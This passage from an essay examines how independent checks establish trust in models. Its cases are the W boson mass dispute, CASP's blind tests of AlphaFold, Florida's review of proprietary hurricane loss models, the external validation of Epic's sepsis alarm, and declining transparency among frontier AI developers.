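The mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak force, is a harder case because nobody can repeat the measurement that disagrees with the others. Fermilab's CDF collaboration published it in 2022, using data from the Tevatron, a collider that closed in 2011. CDF's value was 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, while the Standard Model predicts about 80,357 ± 6. In 2024 two experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider reported values close to the prediction, 80,366.5 ± 15.9 from ATLAS and 80,360.2 ± 9.9 from CMS. CDF and CMS differ by more than five standard deviations, so at least one of them has made a mistake or badly underestimated its uncertainty.

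Most of the evidence suggests that the error was CDF's, since other experiments had also found lower values. But nobody has publicly shown what went wrong. CDF had tested its methods on the Z boson, whose mass physicists know very precisely, and got the right answer. The test is imperfect in the way Collins described, because a W decays partly into a neutrino that escapes the detector, whereas a Z can decay into two particles that the detector records. Physicists can reanalyze CDF's data, but they cannot collect more.

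ATLAS and CMS also shouldn't be counted as two fully independent results against CDF, because they use the same collider and all three teams depend on related models of how quarks share a proton's momentum. A result close to the Standard Model's prediction shouldn't count as proof that ATLAS and CMS were competent either, because the measurements are supposed to test that prediction.

### What a second builder must not share

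As with a climate model, rerunning BMW's program on BMW's snapshots would reveal a copying error or a faulty computer but not a mistaken assumption. A separate calculation can expose a bad choice if the second group chose differently, but both groups must be calculating the same quantity. Aliberti and colleagues had to define a common idealised world, in which the up and down quarks have equal masses and there are no electric effects, before some of the windows could be compared exactly.

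| If both groups share | Their agreement could hide |
|---|---|
| Random snapshots | The same statistical fluke |
| Discretisation | The same error in extrapolating to zero spacing |
| Corrections and measured inputs | The same shift in every result |
| Analysis code or analysts | The same bug or habit |
| Knowledge of the answer | A search for errors that stopped once the results matched |

A laboratory that rebuilt an AI model with the developer's data and code would share most of the items in the table with the developer. The muon groups also share something the table omits, the theory of the strong force. Their agreement counts as verification, but validation still requires a measurement. The measurements are only partly independent too, because Fermilab reused Brookhaven's magnet. A team at J-PARC in Japan is preparing an experiment that uses a largely different method.

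## Protein structure prediction: a learned model tested by its field

People who predict the shapes of proteins are tested every two years on shapes that almost nobody has seen, so they don't need to hide the answer from themselves with secret multipliers, as the muon groups had to. These tests gave biologists good reason to rely on AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the company DeepMind, although nobody can say how it arrives at a particular shape.

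A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, and that structure largely determines what the protein does. Researchers can determine the structure in a laboratory, for example by scattering X-rays off a crystal of the protein, but this is slow and expensive. Biologists have therefore wanted for decades to predict a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence alone.

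### A test with unpublished answers

The test is called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, and has run since 1994. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, describe how the organisers ran the fourteenth round, in 2020:

1. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures that they are about to solve, or have solved but not published. In 2020, 39 laboratories and teams from 15 countries did so.
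2. The organisers send out the amino-acid sequences.
3. Each group returns its predicted structures, usually within three weeks, with an error estimate for every atom. Automatic servers get 72 hours.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures.
5. CASP publishes all the predictions and analyses, and the participants meet to discuss them.

Under the rules for CASP's latest round, assessors cannot compete in the part they assess, and participants may not contact them directly (CASP, 2026). Obtaining the experimental structures used to check the predictions took CASP very little effort, because experimenters were going to solve them anyway.

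The usual score, GDT_TS, measures how closely a predicted backbone matches the experimental one. The assessors calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), then average the four percentages. For example, a prediction for a chain of 100 amino acids scores 89 if 70 of them lie within 1 ångström, 90 within 2, 96 within 4 and all 100 within 8.

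CASP has often reported poor results. One category tests whether programs can predict which amino acids end up touching, and its results did not improve significantly between 2000 and 2014. In *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, CASP co-founder John Moult told The Scientist that researchers would have stuck with some favourite methods for years if the tests had not shown that they "were duds". Credentials need this kind of record to count as evidence, since the community did not decide which predictions had succeeded.

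### The 2020 result

Ninety-seven groups entered in 2020. To rank them, CASP counts how many standard deviations each group's prediction is above the average for that target, then adds these up. According to CASP's *TS Analysis*, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 over 92 targets, and the next best group, David Baker's at the University of Washington, scored 90.8. AlphaFold 2's median error along the backbone was about 1 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best method. Other groups got a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

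The organisers judged about two-thirds of the best predictions to be as accurate as experiments. The day after the result, the structural biologist Frank von Delft objected to the phrase "on par" in the mailing-list thread *alpha-Fold 2?* (2020), asking, "Who is it that does the considering for us?" The question was fair because the threshold was a GDT_TS of 90, which the organisers had inferred partly from where the results of earlier rounds levelled off on easy targets. Hacking warned that a community can vindicate itself by setting its own pass mark.

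Better evidence came from using the predictions. X-ray data from a crystal lack some of the information needed to reconstruct the structure, and an accurate enough model can supply it. With a poor model, the reconstruction usually fails. Experimenters used CASP predictions to solve three structures from the 2020 round that they had been unable to solve before. A prediction also exposed a mistake in an experimental structure. In another case, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did.

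AlphaFold 2's high score did not show how it had produced its predictions. DeepMind ran the program itself and entered the category open to human experts, so outsiders could not tell from the score how much its staff had helped. DeepMind's conference presentation also gave less detail than CASP expects. CASP encourages groups to release their code but cannot require it. The delay in publishing the details caused controversy until DeepMind released the full method and extensive code in 2021. By then Baker's group had reported similar accuracy with its own program, so researchers outside DeepMind could build such a model as well as test one.

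### Confidence scores and where they mislead

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) also set up a free database, which held more than 200 million predicted structures by 2024. That is about a thousand times as many as laboratories have determined, so although experimenters can check any one prediction, they can check only a tiny fraction of the total. Users therefore depend on AlphaFold 2's *confidence score*, an estimate from 0 to 100 of how accurately the program has placed each amino acid.

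In 2020, AlphaFold 2's estimates of its own error scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Outsiders did much worse at judging its predictions in a separate exercise on ten proteins from the COVID-19 virus. Many groups submitted structures. Others used programs to estimate which were the most accurate, and the programs disagreed. When laboratories later solved two of the ten, AlphaFold's structures were by far the best, but only one program had ranked an AlphaFold structure first, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that programs which look for consensus failed because the best structures were far from what everyone else had predicted. Biologists who relied on agreement among the predicted structures would have reached the wrong answer here, and only experiments could reveal the mistake.

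In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's predictions directly with X-ray data. Many matched closely, but even some very high-confidence predictions had parts at the wrong angle to each other or errors in local detail. One reason is that AlphaFold 2 does not account for everything that surrounds a protein in a cell. One of its worst results in 2020 was for a piece of a bacterial flagellum, which takes its shape partly from neighbouring copies of itself that the predictors were not told about.

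AlphaFold's confidence scores are harder to interpret where two proteins meet. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert the scores for these interfaces into probabilities that a prediction meets a given standard. If a probability of 70 per cent is well calibrated, about 70 in 100 such predictions meet the standard, which the raw score does not guarantee. The conversion is learned from complexes with known structures, so it may not hold for unfamiliar kinds. This matters more now that the public database covers complexes. *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, in The Scientist, reports that almost two million high-confidence predictions have been added.

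### Ortmann's counterexample

Koskinen argued that nobody can answer for an instrument that is opaque to everyone. In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. He argues that scientists who rely on an opaque system need good empirical evidence that it is reliable in the context where they use it, and trustworthy researchers who evaluated it properly, but they don't need anyone who understands it.

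AlphaFold 2 refutes the claim that somebody must understand the instrument. But under Ortmann's second condition, users must trust the evaluators instead. CASP makes this easy because its assessors can't enter the part they judge, and anyone who doubts them can download the predictions and the experimental structures and repeat the comparison. If DeepMind had tested AlphaFold 2 only on proteins it chose itself and published a single average, Ortmann's conditions might still have been met, but outsiders would have had little way of knowing.

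One possible objection is that this is what the philosopher Eamon Duede calls *brute inductivism*, inferring that a model will work because it has worked before. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (2025) points out that past success does not guarantee success in new settings. CASP partly answers this objection because it sorts its targets by how much they resemble known structures. AlphaFold 2's typical score fell only from about 95 on the easiest targets to about 85 on the hardest, so its success did not depend on having close relatives of the target in its training data. The objection is much stronger for antibodies bound to their targets, where good results on single proteins were a poor guide. Ortmann's qualification "for a given context" is therefore important, and someone has to test the model in each context.

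### Zakharova on knowledge that nobody has

Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks whether a predicted structure that no one has checked can be scientific knowledge. She presents three claims that are plausible separately but cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An unconfirmed prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
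3. Scientific knowledge cannot be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human knows it or has any way to get at it.

No human knows a general principle from which AlphaFold's predictions follow. Zakharova keeps the first two claims and gives up the third. She relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science as a whole can know something that no individual does. On his account, knowledge must take the form of claims, come from a system with mechanisms that filter out falsehoods, and feed into further research or decisions. Zakharova thinks AlphaFold's predictions meet all three conditions, and that the principle of folding hidden in the network arguably does too.

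The weakest part of her argument is the assumption that the network contains a hidden principle, and she leaves open whether it is the real one. The 2020 round gives some reason to doubt the assumption. AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted the shapes of the parts of proteins that hold zinc atoms or haem groups, although its calculation included neither. A program that worked from the physics of folding would presumably need them. The network seems to have learned, at least in part, what folded proteins look like, which is very useful but is not a principle of how they fold.

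In her 2025 revision, Zakharova considers a simpler solution, amending the second claim so that a prediction can also qualify if it comes from enough data through good methods of filtering truth from error. She rejects this because it would show only that AlphaFold is reliable, which she assumes from the start. But someone deciding whether to use a predicted structure needs to know only whether it is reliable, and the amended claim avoids crediting science with a principle that nobody can state. Zakharova also suggests that the network may confirm its own predictions internally through repeated testing and updating. That would not be the kind of confirmation that matters here, because nothing outside the network is involved.

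Her account depends on CASP as much as Ortmann's does. She says that AlphaFold is not an oracle because science checks and corrects it, most rigorously through blind comparison with experiments. Without such checks, AlphaFold would be hard to distinguish from the "science guru" with a good record whom she imagines and dismisses. Song (2026) goes further and locates the reliability of AI predictions in their ties to other scientific products and communities, rather than in mere correspondence to external objects. But in the exercise on the COVID-19 virus, the community's methods ranked the best structures badly, and it was comparison with the proteins themselves that showed which structures were best.

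Zakharova also says that most scientists take the predictions at face value. Structural biologists, who are best placed to run an experiment when they have doubts, may be more cautious. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog sceptical of the larger claims for AlphaFold, cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6 per cent of structural biologists "usually or always trust the results".

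### AlphaFold 3 and the fight over its code

In May 2024 *Nature* published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This time the paper came without code. Researchers could use a website, but they could not test drug-like molecules of their choice on it, so they could not check one of the paper's most important claims. Hundreds signed an open letter of protest to the journal. DeepMind promised to release the code and did so that November, making the weights available to academics on request.

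The weights are still not freely available. Scientists can download them for certain non-commercial uses "at Google DeepMind's sole discretion", according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's scientific work, said it had to balance scientists' access against its parent company's wish to pursue drug discovery through a sister firm, Isomorphic Labs. AlphaFold 2 was published in enough detail for others to learn from it, but its successor had become commercially valuable.

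Mohammed AlQuraishi, now at Columbia University, co-founded OpenFold in 2021 to reproduce AlphaFold's advances openly. Drug companies pay for the computing, which costs millions of dollars, because they do not want to depend on Google. In return, they get early access and a say in research priorities. OpenFold releases the models with their training data and source code.

Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports a comparison of structure prediction models on 1,056 structures of proteins bound to small molecules. OpenFold3 made highly accurate predictions for about a third of them, and Boltz-2, another open model, did so for about 40 per cent. A version of OpenFold3 trained further on 20,167 confidential structures from five drug companies did so for more than half. The structures stayed on each company's computers, and the companies shared only changes to the model's weights. The comparison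 has not been peer reviewed, and independent researchers cannot freely test the further-trained version, which was the most accurate.

Developers also publish their own scores. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub (2026) openly released ESMFold2 and announced that it led the standard benchmarks for predicting how proteins bind to one another and to antibodies. The open release lets others check this claim, but the announcement alone is weaker evidence than a CASP result.

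### From 2024 to the 2026 round

CASP's 2024 round was less dramatic. For single proteins, no category of targets was too hard for the field as a whole, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the prediction of their basic folds nearly solved. Protein complexes were harder. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30 per cent of the targets were very hard, especially antibodies bound to antigens, and each team got only about a quarter of those right.

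Most groups in that assessment built on AlphaFold 3 or on AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes. Because so many shared code, the more than 100 groups represented far fewer independent methods, and agreement among them would be weak evidence that a structure was correct. Protein scientists could still find a shared error by experiment, an advantage over climate modellers, who cannot yet check their projections for 2100 against measurements.

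For 2026 CASP's organisers chose areas where neural networks still do badly, including antibodies, drug-like molecules and RNA, and 269 groups registered. On 30 November 2026, as the participants met in Rome, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported several first places for a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Centre in Tianjin, including for single proteins and for complexes involving antibodies. The team's program runs several prediction engines and picks the best candidate. Xinhua's information came from the supercomputer centre, but CASP publishes every prediction, so others can check the results.

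The people who run the test have less secure funding than those who enter it. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024) lists a US government grant of $638,990 for that fiscal year and a project end date of 31 May 2025. CASP still held its 2026 round, and its website continues to credit the same federal institute as sponsor. Its scientific advisers include Baker and DeepMind's John Jumper, who won shares of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Baker for designing new proteins and Jumper for AlphaFold. Their seats on the board give them no part in the scoring.

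## Hurricane loss models and a hospital sepsis alarm: proprietary models under outside review

Insurers in Florida set part of the price of home insurance with hurricane models that commercial vendors keep secret. A state commission has to accept a model before an insurer can use it to justify a rate. Hundreds of American hospitals use another secret model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals had been using it for about three years when outside researchers published a large test, in which it performed poorly.

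### From imaginary storms to an insurance rate

A hurricane loss model, also called a catastrophe model, generates thousands of years of simulated storms. For each storm, it estimates the wind at an address, the damage to the building there, and how much the insurer would pay. Suppose the insurer would have to pay for damage to a family's house in 400 of 10,000 simulated years, at an average of $15,000 each time. The payments total $6 million, an average of $600 per simulated year, so the insurer has to charge the family at least $600 a year to cover hurricane damage.

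Simulating more years makes the average steadier but doesn't improve the assumptions. If a second vendor assumes the same storms do 20 per cent more damage, its figure will be $720 however many years it simulates. Severe hurricanes are too rare to show quickly which vendor is right.

The Florida legislature created the Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995. It wanted insurance rates to be "neither excessive nor inadequate", according to the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025). An insurer asking the state regulator to approve a rate must use methods or models that the commission has found accurate or reliable, and may not adjust them.

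### What a vendor has to go through

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) sets out the current procedure:

1. The commission publishes its standards and revises them every odd-numbered year. The latest set has 38, covering weather, statistics, damage to buildings, insurance calculations, software and general matters such as staff qualifications.
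2. A vendor answers every standard in a written submission. It also runs its model on the same insured properties as its rivals and reports the results in a set format. Vendors have until 1 November 2026 to apply under the latest standards.
3. The commissioners meet to list gaps in the documents and doubts about the model.
4. A *professional team* of meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists visits the vendor. It can inspect data, code and trade secrets. It also has the vendor run the model while it watches, so that the vendor can't recalibrate the model just to produce the desired results.
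5. The vendor explains its trade secrets to the commissioners in a closed session. They may not vote there, and they hand over their notes to the vendor before they leave.
6. The commissioners vote by roll call in public. A model that fails one standard fails altogether, though the vendor can appeal.
7. Acceptance expires. For models that pass under the latest standards, it will end on 1 November 2029.

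In the last round, the team visited Moody's from 3 to 6 March 2025, according to the commission's *Moody's Professional Team Report* (2025). The commission accepted the company's model on 12 June, as Mixides (2025) reported in *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications*.

Vendors must also tell the commission if they discover that the model their customers are using differs from the accepted one. If expected losses for any ZIP code differ by more than 1 per cent, acceptance is suspended at once. The vendor then has 60 days to correct the model, or the commission withdraws its acceptance. The commission can therefore take a model out of use, which no climate intercomparison can do.

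The closed session exists because vendors would not explain their models at public meetings, where competitors could listen. In 2005 the Florida legislature exempted their trade secrets from the state's open-government laws. According to a legislative analysis published by the Florida Senate, the reason was that if a vendor published everything, others could replicate the model and it would lose all its value. The commission reports that vendors have been willing to reveal all their secrets in the closed session, although they may withhold anything that a contract with a third party forbids them to disclose.

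As with nuclear weapons codes, the people who inspect the program can't tell the public what they saw. But Florida's inspectors don't work for the organisation that wrote it. The state considers conflicts of interest when hiring them and pays them from the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers after hurricanes. The fund's chief operating officer and the head of Citizens, the state-backed insurer, both sit on the commission. Their organisations have an interest in what the models predict, but neither profits from selling one.

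### Weak points in Florida's review

The team of experts who read the code verifies the vendor's information, but it has no vote on the model, and the rules forbid it to give an opinion on whether the model is appropriate. The experts also may not tell commissioners the trade secrets they learn. The vendor presents those to the commissioners in the closed session, where the team confirms that the vendor's account matches what it showed them on site. A commissioner can ask to join a visit, but only to observe the team's work. This arrangement protects the vendor's secrets, but it leaves the decision to people who know less about the model than the team does.

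This makes the commissioners' own expertise important, and much of it was missing last year. The law provides for twelve members. On 1 November 2025, all five seats that Florida's chief financial officer fills were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The remaining seven members were the minimum needed for a valid meeting, so one absence would have prevented a vote. The commission's June 2025 letter to Moody's, sent two weeks after the commission accepted the company's model, already listed the meteorology and statistics seats as vacant on its letterhead.

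The commission's definition of "accurate" is also weaker than the ordinary one. A model is accurate if it meets the commission's standards, which the commission says "cannot necessarily mean" that it conforms exactly to known facts. Hacking's worry about communities that judge themselves by their own standards applies here. Still, one standard requires vendors to replicate the losses from known hurricanes, and one form compares a model's output with claims paid by Citizens. But the vendor may treat that form as a trade secret, so the public may not see some of the best evidence.

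Jessica Weinkle and Roger Pielke Jr. made a broader criticism in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017). They argue that modellers choose among conflicting scientific theories of hurricane risk partly according to the outcomes they prefer. If so, a model includes a political judgment about how much risk society should pay to cover, and inspecting the code can't settle whether that judgment is right.

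The procedure also allows accepted models to disagree. Six models met the 2023 standards, five from companies and one from the public sector. The commission judges each model independently, and the professional team may not discuss rival models during a visit. A vendor that offers its model on two computer platforms must show that expected losses match to the third decimal place, but the commission does not require different vendors' models to match. Two accepted models could therefore give expected losses of $600 and $720 for the same house, and an insurer would have a reason to choose whichever supported the rate it wanted. Outsiders can at least look for such gaps, because vendors report expected losses by ZIP code in the same format, much as climate centres do for CMIP.

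The regulator can also check vendors' results against the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, which is based at Florida International University and has passed every review since the 2006 standards. Insurers have to supply loss data for the model, and the regulator may use it when reviewing rates unless the commission finds it inaccurate or unreliable, according to Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*. The professional team also inspected this model in May 2025, according to the commission's *FIU Professional Team Report* (2025). So besides reading a vendor's code, the state can calculate the losses with a model built by other people, as Los Alamos and Livermore do for each other's warheads.

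In its 2025 standards, the commission added two on artificial intelligence, one on its use generally and one on its use in writing software. Vendors must show the team their policy for AI-assisted programming and, in the closed session, cover some of the checks on AI use.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic records software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version was a fairly simple formula that combined a patient's data into a risk score. Hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

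The usual measure of such a model is the AUC (area under the curve), on which the face classifier scored 0.954. Here it is how often the model scores a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't. Suppose the model gives scores of 8 and 4 to two patients who develop sepsis, and 5, 3 and 2 to three who don't. Pairing each patient in the first group with each in the second makes six pairs. The model ranks all of them correctly except the 4 against the 5, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

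In 2021 Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*. They took the scores that Epic's model had produced during 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital, and compared them with the patients who developed sepsis. They didn't need Epic's code for this. The results were much worse than Epic's own figures:

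- The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.
- At the threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67 per cent.
- It nevertheless raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, and that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. The first defence is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than 67 per cent of cases. Nor would it have changed the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients regardless of the threshold. The point about tuning is better, since a hospital's patients may differ from those on whom Epic developed the model. But it implies that hospitals could not judge from Epic's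 published accuracy how well the model would work for them.

Tests elsewhere support that conclusion. Outside evaluations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The gap between Epic's results and other people's is probably due in part to the model counting antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whom doctors had already identified as possibly infected.

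### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that uses a more complex method and that each hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis, in four American health systems. To compare the hospitals, they chose a score threshold for each one that would catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they counted.

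| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the outside results were in line with the developer's. Epic had found AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The researchers cite a video call with two Epic employees for these figures. On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version scored higher at every site.

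Even a model with a good AUC gives staff many false alarms, because few patients have sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients like those in the Michigan test, about 41 would have sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them, along with about 163 of the 959 patients without sepsis.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before they had a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model detected about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases instead of 60.

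The test is also not quite independent of the model. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture to look for infection. An alert might prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the model seem right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but found that the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. They did not test whether the alarm saved lives.

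Epic's revision shows that outside criticism can lead to a better product, but in August 2025 Epic said that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version. It said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new one.

### Why one review came first

The most obvious reason is legal. A vendor whose hurricane model hasn't passed review can't sell it to a Florida insurer for setting rates, so it has a strong motive to let inspectors examine it. Hospitals could switch on Epic's model before anyone had accepted it. The legislature wanted a check on the rates it requires insurers to justify, while hospitals were buying the alarm as an add-on to a records system they already used.

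Florida also pays for its review out of a state fund, whereas a hospital has to find its own statisticians. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. The 2021 test came from a university hospital that had the researchers to do it. Large university hospitals have also built their own sepsis models, some with better reported results, but most hospitals could not do the same. For a smaller hospital, a published test from elsewhere is only a rough guide, particularly for the second version of the model. Each hospital in the 2026 study had trained that version on different patients, and the score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

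The third difference is who has the facts needed to check the model, and how soon they have them. Hospitals learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, and they keep the records. A large hospital sees more than a thousand cases in a few months. It can compare the model's output with its own outcomes, a check called *external validation*, without access to the code. Insurers have claims data too, but they may wait decades for enough severe storms to separate a good model from a bad one. Inspection before use is therefore more important for hurricane models.

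By the same reasoning, the late check of the sepsis model is harder to excuse. A hospital can run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, and compare the scores with outcomes before anyone relies on them. The four health systems in the 2026 study silently recorded the old version's scores after the new version had taken over the alerts. They could not run both versions silently at once because their staff already depended on the alarm. Lawmakers writing AI audit laws face a similar choice about timing, since a check is easiest to act on before users depend on the model.

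## Frontier AI: how few developers there are and which checks that removes

About eleven companies lead the development of frontier AI. That is more than the three groups that reached the highest precision in the muon calculation, or the two laboratories that write the codes for American warheads. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that five American developers had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* also mentions six leading Chinese firms, which together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

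Universities have almost dropped out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them on their own, and universities built one. (Epoch AI's staff decide which models are notable, so this is not a census.)

The number of developers therefore can't by itself explain why frontier AI would be harder to check than the muon. The difficulty depends more on what the developers publish, where their critics work and how much their models differ.

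### What a frontier model costs

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis, and part of its larger neighbour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

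These sums also pay for research and for answering customers' requests, so they do not show what one model costs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined 13 developers and found that only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, had disclosed the cost of their flagship models. IBM reported spending $10 million on its model: $4 million to process the data, $2 million to search for good settings, $2 million for the final run on the bulk of the data and $2 million for later training. Someone who reused IBM's data and settings could repeat the final run for $2 million, but an independent replication would cost several times as much. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $10 million, the reported cost of IBM's model, on computing in a little over two hours.

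Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much computation was used to train a secret model from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. Without that information, Epoch AI can infer the computation by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose computation it knows. Nobody can use this estimate to check whether the scores are plausible, because it is derived from them. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that it had limited data on the training computation of closed frontier models after early 2025.

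### What the companies no longer publish

Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 items of information, with one point for each item disclosed. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of the fall came from stricter scoring, as the team tightened many items and kept only nine unchanged. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The share of contacted companies that agreed to report on themselves fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

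The table gives the percentage of available points that six companies earned on six topics. The first five companies are the developers with the most computing power. Wan and colleagues scored the flagship models of May 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company got its training data | 25 | 33 | 33 | 8 | 0 | 100 | 31 |
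| What the training data contain | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Computation | 0 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 11 | 100 | 26 |
| Basic facts about the model | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 38 |
| Risks | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 32 |
| Rules for users | 100 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 69 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose a fair amount about risks and what customers may do, but almost nothing about how they built their models. None of the 13 companies discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports.

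Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that secrecy is largely a company's choice. IBM's column supports this, although IBM probably has less to lose from openness, since rivals would gain little from copying a $10 million model. Wan and colleagues also note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from saying what they trained on.

Google was late with the model card for Gemini 2.5, a summary of the model and its tests, and British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Broken commitments matter especially on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust, which *Foundation models for research* (Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven, 2025) contrasts with Baier's. For Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that they are committed to doing it and relying on them to keep that commitment.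 A passenger can therefore trust a pilot who feels no particular goodwill towards her, and the public could trust an AI company whose motives it doubts, provided the company made specific commitments and kept them.

### Fewer people who can judge a training run

MacKenzie and Spinardi found that weapons designers developed much of their judgment by designing and testing. If training a large model is similar, most of the people who could tell whether a frontier run went well probably work for one of the developers.

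Academia has plenty of AI researchers. Universities produced 68 per cent of AI papers in 2024, and companies 11.5 per cent. Papers by companies alone fell from 19 of the 100 most cited in 2022 to six in 2024, though companies still publish, and Google staff contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Stanford HAI reports that all of this growth went to academia and also that industry's share stayed flat. These can't both be strictly true, but either way the drift of new PhDs into industry has stopped for now.

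A doctorate doesn't replace practical experience, though. In 2025, a university built one notable model alone, and universities working with companies built five more. Those collaborations may be one of the few ways academics can get close to a large training run.

### Critics who change jobs, and rivals who do business

In October 2025 Kevin Klyman, second author of the transparency index, joined Google. His colleagues disclosed the move, stated that the scores were final before he left, and had another author review his contributions. Nothing suggests he was lenient with Google, which got no points for basic facts about its model. But few people know enough to do such work, and the companies they would criticise can pay them very well. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages. A critic who hopes for such an offer may soften a report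 without being asked to.

Rival developers have the skill to criticise one another, but many also do business together. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing power from Google, and Anthropic also rents it from xAI. A developer that publicly criticises another's safety record may therefore be criticising its own supplier or customer.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Comparing models from eleven developers provides fewer than eleven independent checks if the models tend to be wrong in the same way. In the climate example, 30 models were equivalent to about three independent ones because their errors were correlated. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that language models' wrong answers are also systematically correlated, and used the errors to build a taxonomy of the models.

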